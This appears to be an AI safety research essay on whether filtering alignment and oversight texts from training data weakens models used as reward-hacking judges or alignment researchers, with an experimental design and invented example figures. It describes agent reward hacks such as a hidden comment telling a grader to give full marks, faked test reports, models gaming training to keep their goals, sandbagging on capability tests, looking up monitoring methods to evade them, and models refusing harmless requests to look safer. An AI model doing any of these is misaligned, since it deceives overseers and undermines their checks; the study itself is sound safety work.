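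So a filtered model can learn to behave properly on a subject it knows almost nothing about, at least if the developer filtered tokens. This seems to conflict with the toxicity experiments, in which filtering made models worse at recognising the kind of text it removed. The researchers suggest that a filtered model can recognise medical text because it has rarely or never seen the words. Toxic remarks mostly use familiar words, so the model has to learn what makes a combination of them offensive.

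Another of their tests supports this explanation. Probes trained on the filtered models' internal activity separated medical text from other text almost as well as probes trained on an unfiltered model's activity, but they were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed.

Reward hacks are more like toxic remarks than like medicine in this respect, because they consist of ordinary code and commands. A judge also has to make distinctions within the subject, such as between a hack and a legitimate shortcut, not just recognize the subject. The refusal results are therefore only weak evidence that a developer could train a filtered model to be a good judge.

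### Keeping two versions of one model

A developer could use an informed version of the model for judging and an uninformed version for the work, instead of restoring the knowledge to one model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests a similar arrangement for dangerous subjects, with a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for trusted users.

Training two large models separately would be expensive. Shilov and colleagues developed a method that produces both in one training run, by confining a subject to a removable part of the model. They divide the model's parameters into a small set, θ_forget, and the rest, θ_retain. The training procedure then depends on the label of each text:

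- If the label marks the text as belonging to the unwanted subject, the model uses all its parameters to read it, but training changes only θ_forget.
- If the label marks the text as ordinary, the procedure sets θ_forget to zero while the model reads it, so that θ_retain learns to work alone.
- If the text has no label, training changes both sets as usual.

Setting θ_forget to zero after training gives the uninformed version, and leaving it in place gives the informed one. The researchers' main experiment aimed to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters, and θ_forget took up only a small fraction of each layer.

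The method works well even when some texts on the subject are unlabelled, because the removable part, θ_forget, already handles the subject and tends to absorb more of it. One test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with 144 million tokens of Spanish left unlabelled. After θ_forget was removed, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it. This could be useful for oversight knowledge, which is hard to label accurately.

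The removal did affect other subjects. Shilov and colleagues measure each loss by how much less training computation an unfiltered model would need to perform equally badly. By this measure, the loss was 99 per cent in biology, 38 per cent in neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and 5 per cent in general knowledge. The loss in the neighbouring subjects was only 7 per cent when the biology articles alone were left out, but rose to 67 per cent when the articles on those subjects were left out too.

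The informed version was less successful. Even with θ_forget in place, its loss in biology was 85 per cent, so it had learned the subject badly. The researchers then enlarged θ_forget and let biology texts change some of the other parameters too. This reduced the informed version's loss to 30 per cent, but the uninformed version's was now 88 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for ordinary filtering.

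A judge made this way would probably know less than an ordinary informed judge, and its uninformed counterpart would know somewhat more than a filtered model. The figures may be quite different for large models. They also measure how well the models predict text, which may not match how well the models would answer questions or judge trajectories.

### What remains secret

A judge that is taught the alignment and evaluation literature after its safety checks keeps that knowledge in every later task. If the checks missed a misalignment, a misaligned model now has the knowledge that the filter was supposed to deny it. The developer can limit the danger by using the judge only to read trajectories and return verdicts. A developer that keeps both a filtered and an informed version must also avoid using the informed one as an agent, even where it would do the work better.

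A prompt supplies the missing definitions for one use only, because it does not change the model's parameters. But an agent that reads the judge's explanation of its verdict before trying again learns what the judge looks for, and saved prompts could end up in a later model's training data. A developer could limit this by returning only a score and keeping the prompts out of future training, although an agent that trains on the scores may still find out what the judge misses.

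The biology results that make prompts promising for judges also reveal a problem with filtering. An agent that can search the web may find a description of the monitoring methods and use it almost as well as if it had learned the methods in training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that filtering has this weakness when the missing information is easy to find, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share it. To keep an agent ignorant, a developer has to control both what it reads in training and what it reads while working.

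Filtering could still help a judge in this situation. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that a model that has not learned a subject will need to reason about it at length, giving monitors more to examine. An agent that has to look up how its overseers work may also leave a record of the search in its trajectory. Even an uninformed judge might question why an agent assigned to count the days between dates was reading about monitoring.

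## Whether ignorance makes a model less useful for alignment research

A judge that grades a single trajectory may need only a definition in its prompt, but a model that helps with alignment research has to know what other people have tried and why it failed. Partly for this reason, one researcher on Tice and colleagues' experiment did not expect to recommend filtering. The researcher thought it would make models' understanding of AI dramatically worse, which would make them less useful for automating alignment research and for advising policymakers and the public about the risks of building superhuman AI.

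A commenter in another discussion of self-fulfilling misalignment hoped that a slightly superhuman AI could work out how to align far more powerful ones, but did not see how it could do so without studying how those systems might fail. The same commenter expected AIs to rediscover hostile or deceptive behaviour as they became superhuman, whatever the filter removed. The second claim weakens the first, because a model that can work out how to deceive its overseers can presumably also work out how another model might do it. Filtering would then slow its research rather than prevent it. The delay could still be substantial, because much of the literature describes ideas that did not work, and a model that had not read it might try many of them again.

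### Ways around the objection

The person who proposed the broadest filtering called this objection fair but said it applies only to plans that use AI for alignment research. The commenter described a different kind of plan, in which AI systems do ordinary science and engineering until they can help create an enhanced or simulated human mind, which then works on alignment. For that plan, the commenter would probably filter out much more than strategies for hostile AIs. But most plans for overseeing very capable systems rely on AI to do alignment research, and for those the proposer would teach the model the subject after its safety checks.

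A developer could also use different models for research and for judging, and give only the research model access to the literature. That would avoid weakening the research, but the informed model would be working on the methods that the developer wants to keep from misaligned models. It would also leave an uninformed judge to check the research. The best judges on HackBench still missed many hacks in research runs, and an uninformed judge might miss more.

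Another suggestion was to edit the worrying texts instead of removing them, for example by having an AI insert comments that disapprove of what the fictional AI does. The person who suggested it admitted it sounded far-fetched. If it worked, the model would keep the knowledge and be less likely to imitate the fictional AI, but a misaligned model could still learn how people monitor it.

If imitation is the only concern, filtering may not be worth any loss to research, because adding positive texts improved behaviour more than filtering did in the Tice experiment. But O'Brien, a co-author, also raises evasion as a concern. Without filtering, future models will train on detailed accounts of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks it is unclear how much this would help a misaligned model. A researcher designing better monitors would also want to read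 those accounts.

### Five research jobs

Alignment research covers several jobs, which probably depend on oversight knowledge to different degrees. Suppose a laboratory wants an AI system to help fix a small model that can answer a question correctly but gives a false answer when a user pressures it. The last column of the table is a judgement about what each job involves, not a measurement.

| Job | In the example | Oversight knowledge needed |
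|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Write the training code, start the runs and repair crashes | Very little |
| Improving a stated metric | Try training methods until the score on an honesty test rises | Little, if somebody else has chosen a sound test |
| Proposing methods | Suggest training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure | Some, mainly what others have tried |
| Designing evaluations | Build a test that separates lying from not knowing | A good deal, including how a model might pass without being honest |
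| Criticising a safety argument | Decide whether a higher honesty score means the model is safe to release | The most, because the critic has to think of what the argument leaves out |

### Running experiments

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper and asked it to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for computing hardware, and access to the open web. The unpublished paper's authors graded the agent's paper as they would a submission. The researchers ran this test with two unpublished papers.

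The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both results, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. When the researchers repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failings. The agents were therefore much better at running experiments than at the rest of the research.

Running experiments takes programming and machine-learning skill, which a narrow filter would mostly preserve. The broadest filter would also remove machine-learning papers, and that could hurt safety research even if the researchers never asked the model about misalignment. O'Brien's experience with a different restriction suggests how. He uses Claude Fable to manage and monitor training runs for his safety research without trouble. But the model's safeguards flag some work on making training infrastructure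 faster, and he then has to use a weaker model. He does not yet know how much this affects his research, but says it is the first time such safeguards might materially affect it.

### Improving a stated metric

The most impressive results come from research in which the agents try to raise a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten problems, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and shared their results. Each trial trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

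Three to five benchmarks measured each problem. For each benchmark *b*, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would score 20 per cent, not the ordinary average of 25. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero, so an agent could not do well by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

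The highest-scoring method on each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had up to eight hours to write each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems with human submissions. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent.

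The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it will include some luck. The methods may also have done some damage. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their samples were so small that they could have missed a drop of about 10 points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell on all ten problems.

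In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This was a modest version of the commenter's hope that one AI could align a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The score came from Petri, a tool in which one model simulates difficult conversations to draw out bad behaviour and another grades the result. Anthropic has also reported that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

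All these agents were presumably trained on the alignment literature, so their success does not show how much that knowledge contributed. An uninformed agent might have done nearly as well, because the researchers supplied so much information. Each agent in the study of ten problems received a definition of the failure, the names of the benchmarks, the model's current scores and a hint for improving each score. In the briefing on made-up claims, for example, the hint for one benchmark was to answer using only what the passage states.

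The researchers' decision to use several benchmarks also mattered a great deal. When they gave a team just one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material that a model is processing), its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0 and −11.9 per cent, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse. Chen, Wen and Kirchner see their results as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods. An uninformed agent could probably do that search, as long as the people had the oversight knowledge.

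### Proposing methods

The same study comes closest to testing what happens when the literature is withheld from a researcher. Before the agents began, four other agents searched the web for earlier work and wrote a shared survey. Each entry explained a method, when it would help and how to reproduce it step by step. The researchers then repeated the work on sycophancy with some of these resources removed.

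| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best of the first 150 methods |
|---|---|
| Survey, internet and one another's results | 23.3% |
| Survey and internet, but not one another's results | 17.1% |
| Survey and one another's results, but no internet | 29.4% |
| One another's results only | 20.7% |

Comparing the last two rows suggests that the survey improved results by nearly nine percentage points. But the agents also did better without the internet than with it, which is probably chance. The researchers call the findings suggestive. They ran each arrangement only once for the table, and when they repeated one, its results varied by more than the gaps between rows.

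Even a reliable version of this test would not show how much ignorance reduces a model's usefulness. The agents without the survey were still running ordinary Claude Opus 4.8, so they could use whatever it had learned in training. An uninformed model might do much worse without the survey but quite well with it, since each entry was a set of instructions it could follow.

The agents relied on the literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach published in 2023. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. An uninformed model might not have found these approaches, although it might have found others.

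Methods that depart from the usual approaches can still work well. In another test, the researchers accepted a proposal only if a model judged it surprising enough given earlier work. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human researchers' ideas. The novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the simulated conversations, the one for power seeking did much better than the usual approach, but the one for sycophancy did worse. These results don't support keeping a model ignorant, because the judge had to search the literature to decide what was new. A model that had read nothing could easily present an old idea as original.

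Some of the knowledge that mattered was about machine learning in general. When the researchers allowed only supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), the agents' best method for sycophancy closed 4.5 per cent of the gap. The best method closed 18.7 per cent when they also allowed self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the output of a better-behaved version of itself, and 26.4 per cent when there were no restrictions. Most of the remaining gain came from activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity to discourage an unwanted behaviour. A narrow filter would probably keep papers on self-distillation, but it might remove some on steering, because much of that work is in the alignment literature.

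Knowing the literature was not enough on the open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the original authors. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their credit for running the model unspent. They engaged only shallowly with earlier work, though they could search the web throughout. An uninformed agent would have the same problems and might have others, so the study does not show that this knowledge is unimportant.

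### Designing evaluations

In AutoBenchmark, Li and colleagues, who also built HackBench, tested whether an agent can design a good evaluation. The agent, running Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, had to build a benchmark of ten research tasks and improve it over ten rounds. After each round, Muse Spark and a weaker model attempted the tasks, and the agent saw their results. Low scores meant the benchmark was hard, which the researchers wanted as long as the tasks were also sound.

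The researchers varied how much a person told the agent at the start. In one case, the agent received only general rules and chose the subject itself. In another, a person stated the aim in one sentence. In the third, a person wrote a detailed specification and selected the sources. The table gives the results for a benchmark on judging whether a scientific paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. The agent's revisions did not involve Nemotron or Claude Opus 5.

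| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose another subject) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed, with selected sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

One sentence of direction made little difference to the first three models, while detailed direction roughly halved their scores (lower is better). The gain was smaller on a second benchmark, which tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. Detailed direction lowered Claude Opus 5's score on it only from 90.7 to 84.4. Because the person supplied the instructions and the sources together, these results do not show which helped.

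A third benchmark separates them better. In it, a model must repair code that makes training work badly without producing an error message. After five rounds with little progress, the researchers continued the run in two ways, using the same sources for both. In one, a person told the agent to set tasks lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade each repair by how the program behaved. In the other, the agent worked alone. The guided version was harder for Muse Spark, which scored 64.2 on it and 88.1 on the other. The agent could evidently carry out good instructions that it had not thought of itself.

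The agent had presumably been trained on a good deal of text about evaluation and still needed this help, so a lack of oversight knowledge probably wasn't the cause. These benchmarks also test research skills, not misalignment. A model designing a test for deception would have to consider whether the tested model might notice the test and behave well because of it, and a designer that knew nothing about evaluation could easily overlook this.

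AutoBenchmark also provides some evidence on whether models can recognise a faulty evaluation. After each round, Muse Spark judged the benchmark on five criteria, including whether it measured what it was meant to and whether its tasks were feasible. The judge rejected one version because files that the solvers could read revealed the answers. In another case, it objected that two tasks used programming mistakes so well known that the solvers had probably memorised the solutions. It also found that the agent had cited a textbook chapter but saved a university's home page instead.

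Scores alone would not have revealed these faults. Leaked answers produce high scores, but so do easy tasks, and a source can be missing whatever the score. A benchmark with a low score can also be faulty. One version of the benchmark on reviewers' criticisms had the lowest score so far in its run, 47.4, but the judge found it infeasible, and the agent went back to an earlier version.

An uninformed judge could probably have caught all three faults. Finding the leaked answers and the missing chapter required careful reading, recognising the familiar mistakes required knowledge of programming, and the prompt supplied the criteria. But these examples include only faults the judge found, so they do not show what it missed, and none involves a model trying to mislead its evaluators.

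A larger run by Chen, Wen and Kirchner shows how an evaluation can depend on its designer's knowledge of such problems. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version reached 48.02 but had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The researchers had expected this, because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safer, so they had set up a check to reject any version that did. The best version to pass all the checks scored 21.61. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the refusal check.

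A designer who had never read about AI safety might still have thought of that check, since a guard who turns everyone away also keeps out thieves. But the researchers also rejected versions that had become more likely to recognise they were being tested. The idea that a model might behave well only because it has noticed a test comes from the literature a filter would remove.

### Criticising a safety argument

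None of these studies asked a model to criticise an argument that an AI system is safe. The nearest evidence is from Kirgis and colleagues, who told their agents to have other AI systems review the agents' papers. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on with the same approach.

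Many faults in the paper the reviewers read were visible on the page, such as conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. In a safety argument, the hardest faults to find may be omissions. In the example of the model that lies under pressure, suppose the laboratory argues that the model is now safe because its honesty score has risen from 60 to 95 per cent. A critic who knew statistics well could ask how many questions the test contained and whether the improvement holds on new ones. The critic could not ask whether the model had learned to recognise honesty tests, or whether training had taught it to hide its beliefs, without knowing that these things can happen.

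Listing such questions in the prompt would not be enough, because people want help with this job mainly to catch what they have overlooked. Ignorance therefore seems likely to reduce a model's usefulness more in this job than in the other four, although no experiment has tested this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and criticism of safety arguments is an example of such research.

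Advice to policymakers could suffer similarly. Suppose an official asks whether a company should have to test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. An uninformed model might recommend the tests without warning that the company's models could deliberately do badly on them, and the official might not know enough to ask. Web access would help only if the model or the official thought to search for the problem. The risk would be greatest with a filter as broad as the one in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

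## How the cost could be measured directly

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between an uninformed judge and its informed match. Tice and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered models that would suit this comparison, but no study seems to have used them to grade another model's work. The closest follow-up is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which adds text instead of removing it. OpenAI started with a model about the size of its o4-mini that was already informed, because it had been through ordinary pretraining, and trained it further on some of Tice and colleagues' generated documents.

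A direct test would give both models the same cases, with and without definitions in the prompt, and compare how many faults each one catches. The hard parts are choosing the cases and making sure the models differ only in oversight knowledge.

### Choosing the cases

The cases should cover all three kinds of fault, and each kind should include some faults that closely resemble human misconduct and some that don't. The table gives an invented example of each.

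| | Close human counterpart | No close human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A date function stores the answers to the tested questions | A program contains a hidden comment telling the grading model to give full marks |
| Deception | An agent reports a test run that never took place | A model gives the answers that training rewards so that training will leave its goals unchanged |
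| Faulty evaluation | A test leaves its answer key where the agent can read it | A developer checks a model's honesty with a probe of its internal activity, after training the model against the same probe |

People could reasonably disagree about how to sort some of these cases, so several people should sort them before any judge reads them. Cases with more than one fault are harder to sort, and about 39 per cent of all cases in TRACE are labelled with several kinds of hack.

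Each faulty case needs a sound one that looks similar, such as a correct date function that stores the lengths of the months. Deshpande and colleagues did something similar for TRACE by having a model write honest conversations around particular kinds of hack, so that a judge would have to examine them closely before passing them.

The test also needs control cases with ordinary mistakes that a judge can catch using task knowledge alone, such as a date function that miscounts leap years. If the filtered judge misses more of these than the unfiltered one, the filter has damaged that judge's understanding of programming, which probably also explains some of the gap between the two judges in catching hacks.

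Every case needs to contain enough evidence for a verdict. Zheng and colleagues tested a model that worked mainly from the transcript, and it missed 65 per cent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5 per cent of the sound runs. Two judges could both do this badly whatever their training data included. If half the cases lacked enough evidence and the judges scored equally on them, a 20-point gap between the judges on the other half would shrink to 10 points overall.

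The test cases must not reveal the fault that the judge is supposed to find. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives results for Terminal-Wrench, a collection of trajectories in which researchers had told some agents to hack. The judge, GPT-5.4, caught 82 per cent of the hacks at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent when it could read that instruction and the agent's reasoning, but 44 per cent when it saw only the agent's actions. An uninformed judge could read such an instruction as easily as an informed one, so cases like these would hide a gap between them. Deleting the instruction may not be enough, because the agent's reasoning can refer to it.

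The researchers also have to hide their own labels from the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the detectors had no access to one another's outputs or to anything the researchers had used to construct the correct answers, such as the reward without its planted bias.

### Prompts and thresholds

One version of the prompt would contain only the question of whether anything is wrong with the work, and the other would add definitions of reward hacking, deception and faulty evaluation. Existing prompts may need rewriting, since the TRACE prompt already defines reward hacking. The definitions should leave out some of the faults in the test, because the two sides disagree most about faults that aren't defined.

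Definitions might help only because they make a judge more careful. A third prompt, of the same length but with no descriptions of faults, could tell the judge to check every step. If that prompt helped as much as the definitions, the judge needed a reminder to be careful rather than the missing knowledge.

Both judges must also have the same false-positive rate. Otherwise the test might measure how cautious they are, which seems to explain much of Claude Opus 4.5's low score on TRACE. The researchers could ask for a one-word verdict and calculate a suspicion score from the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible words:

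s = log P("faulty") − log P("sound").

The threshold for each model and prompt would be the score that only 5 per cent of a separate set of sound work exceeds. The judge would flag any test case that scores above this threshold. A judge that guessed at random would have a recall of 5 per cent.

The ranking score from the toxicity experiments, which compares random pairs, can fall only slightly even when recall falls a lot. In the Terminal-Wrench results, the score fell from 97 to 92 per cent when the judge no longer had the instruction and the reasoning, while recall at the fixed false-positive rate fell by almost half.

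### An invented result

Suppose the experiment produced these figures for recall, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent throughout. All of them are invented.

| | Unfiltered judge | Filtered judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without definitions | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| With definitions | 74% | 72% | 2 points |

The capability loss is 10 points without definitions and 2 points with them, so the definitions recover 80 per cent of the loss. The filtered judge with definitions does slightly better than the unfiltered judge without them, but comparing those two would understate the loss because a developer could give the definitions to either judge.

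These figures mean little without the number of cases. If each judge reads *n* independent faulty cases, and p₁ and p₂ are the two recall figures, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the gap is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With 100 cases per judge, the 10-point gap has a margin of about 13 points either way, so the interval runs from about −3 to 23. The filtered judge might be much worse or slightly better. With 400 cases per judge, the margin is between 6 and 7 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 17. If the true gap were 10 points, an experiment with 100 cases per judge would produce an interval that excludes zero only about a third of the time, while one with 400 would do so about 85 per cent of the time.

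Measuring how much the definitions recover takes more cases. The gap shrinks by 8 points in the example, but this estimate combines the uncertainty of four recall figures. With 400 independent cases for each figure, its interval runs from about −1 to 17, and excluding zero would take slightly more than 500 for each. Comparisons within the test also need more cases. Measuring a 10-point gap equally well in each of the six cells of the table of faults would take about 400 cases per cell, or 2,400 in all, compared with the 268 conversations with hacks in TRACE.

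Testing both judges on the same cases and comparing their verdicts would require fewer cases than testing them on separate sets. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, both judges catch 55, only the unfiltered judge catches 15, only the filtered judge catches 5, and both miss 25. Recall is 70 per cent for the unfiltered judge and 60 per cent for the filtered one, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 19 points. This interval is narrower than it would be with separate sets because cases that are easy or hard for both judges no longer add noise. However, several trajectories from the same task provide less information than the same number from different tasks, since a judge that misunderstands the task may get all of them wrong.

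### What could mislead

The released models may be too weak to judge at all. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the models cannot handle long-context reasoning or tool use. They can read at most 16,384 tokens at once, which rules out HackBench's trajectories and may rule out some of TRACE's conversations. Short programs like those in *EvilGenie* would be more suitable. If both models still scored close to chance, the gap between them would be close to zero, and someone could mistake this for evidence that filtering does not make a judge worse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a similar problem with medical exams, on which even the unfiltered versions of its smaller models did too badly to show whether filtering had any effect.

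The researchers should therefore test the unfiltered judge first, and continue only if it does clearly better than guessing. A graded measure may detect a difference that verdicts miss. *DETER* measures how much probability a model gives to the right answer, because the accuracy of small models can stay near chance. A probe, like the one Li and colleagues used for toxic language, could show whether the models represent hacks differently from sound work. Neither measure shows how many faults the judge would catch in practice.

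The breadth of the blocklist could instead make the cost look too large. The listed terms include "LLM" and "transformer", so the filter removed a lot of ordinary writing about machine learning and perhaps some about electrical transformers. The control cases would reveal part of the resulting damage. A better comparison would add a third model whose training data omits an equal amount of machine-learning text unrelated to oversight. But that would require another training run, and each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a processor widely used for AI.

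The researchers could use less compute by training one copy of the filtered model on the missing alignment texts and another on the same amount of other machine-learning text. Tice and colleagues used a billion tokens when they added documents at the end of training this way. If only the first copy caught up with the unfiltered judge, the missing alignment texts probably caused the gap. If neither did, the result would be unclear, because models may learn a subject less well when it is taught after pretraining.

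Filtering also misses some material, which would make the cost look smaller than it is. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that it is difficult to remove all harmful material from large training datasets. A model may need only a little of that material to learn from it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* says that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Tice and colleagues designed their blocklist to catch all 230 documents that they had labelled as discussing misaligned AI or conflict with other intelligent beings, but that does not show how many it missed among the documents they had not labelled.

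The filtered model might also pick up some of the missing knowledge after pretraining. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same further training on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 examples about safety. Most of the safety examples concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, so they may teach little about how agents cheat. The researchers could check with a quiz on oversight knowledge. If the filtered model did nearly as well as the unfiltered one, it would not be an uninformed judge, so a small gap in how well the two models judge would be little evidence of how much ignorance impairs a judge.

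The intervals in the example describe two particular models, not filtering in general. Two models trained on the same text in a different order would also differ somewhat, although Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across runs. A result for these models also might not apply to a much larger judge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether filtering one subject can seriously harm a model's abilities in another.

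### Which result would favour which view

Suppose the unfiltered judge does well and the quiz confirms that the filtered judge lacks the relevant knowledge. A small gap between the two judges with both prompts, even on faults without a close human counterpart, would then be evidence that filtering causes little loss. It would extend the claim in *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* from general capability to judging. The interval around the estimated gap would have to be narrow enough to exclude a large loss, since an experiment with too few cases can easily miss one.

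If a large gap remained after the judge was given definitions, especially on faults the definitions do not mention, that would support the view that the loss is large. Closing the gap even on those faults would suggest that the loss is small.

The invented result could support either view. The remaining 2-point gap might be the same for every kind of fault, or it might be an average of no gap on three quarters of the cases and an 8-point gap on the quarter that the definitions do not describe. In the second case, a developer who saw only the average would think the problem almost solved, although the judge would still be much worse at catching new kinds of hack.

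Both sides would be partly right if the filtered judge did worse only on faults without a close human counterpart. A developer could then use it for routine coding work and keep an unfiltered judge for cases that involve training or testing other models. If the filtered judge fell equally far behind on ordinary mistakes, that would be evidence against the filter used, but a narrower filter might still do little harm.

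The filtered judge could also do better than the unfiltered one. If the unfiltered judge gave legitimate shortcuts high suspicion scores, the researchers would have to raise its threshold to keep its false-positive rate at 5 per cent. The unfiltered judge would then miss some real hacks that the filtered judge could catch.
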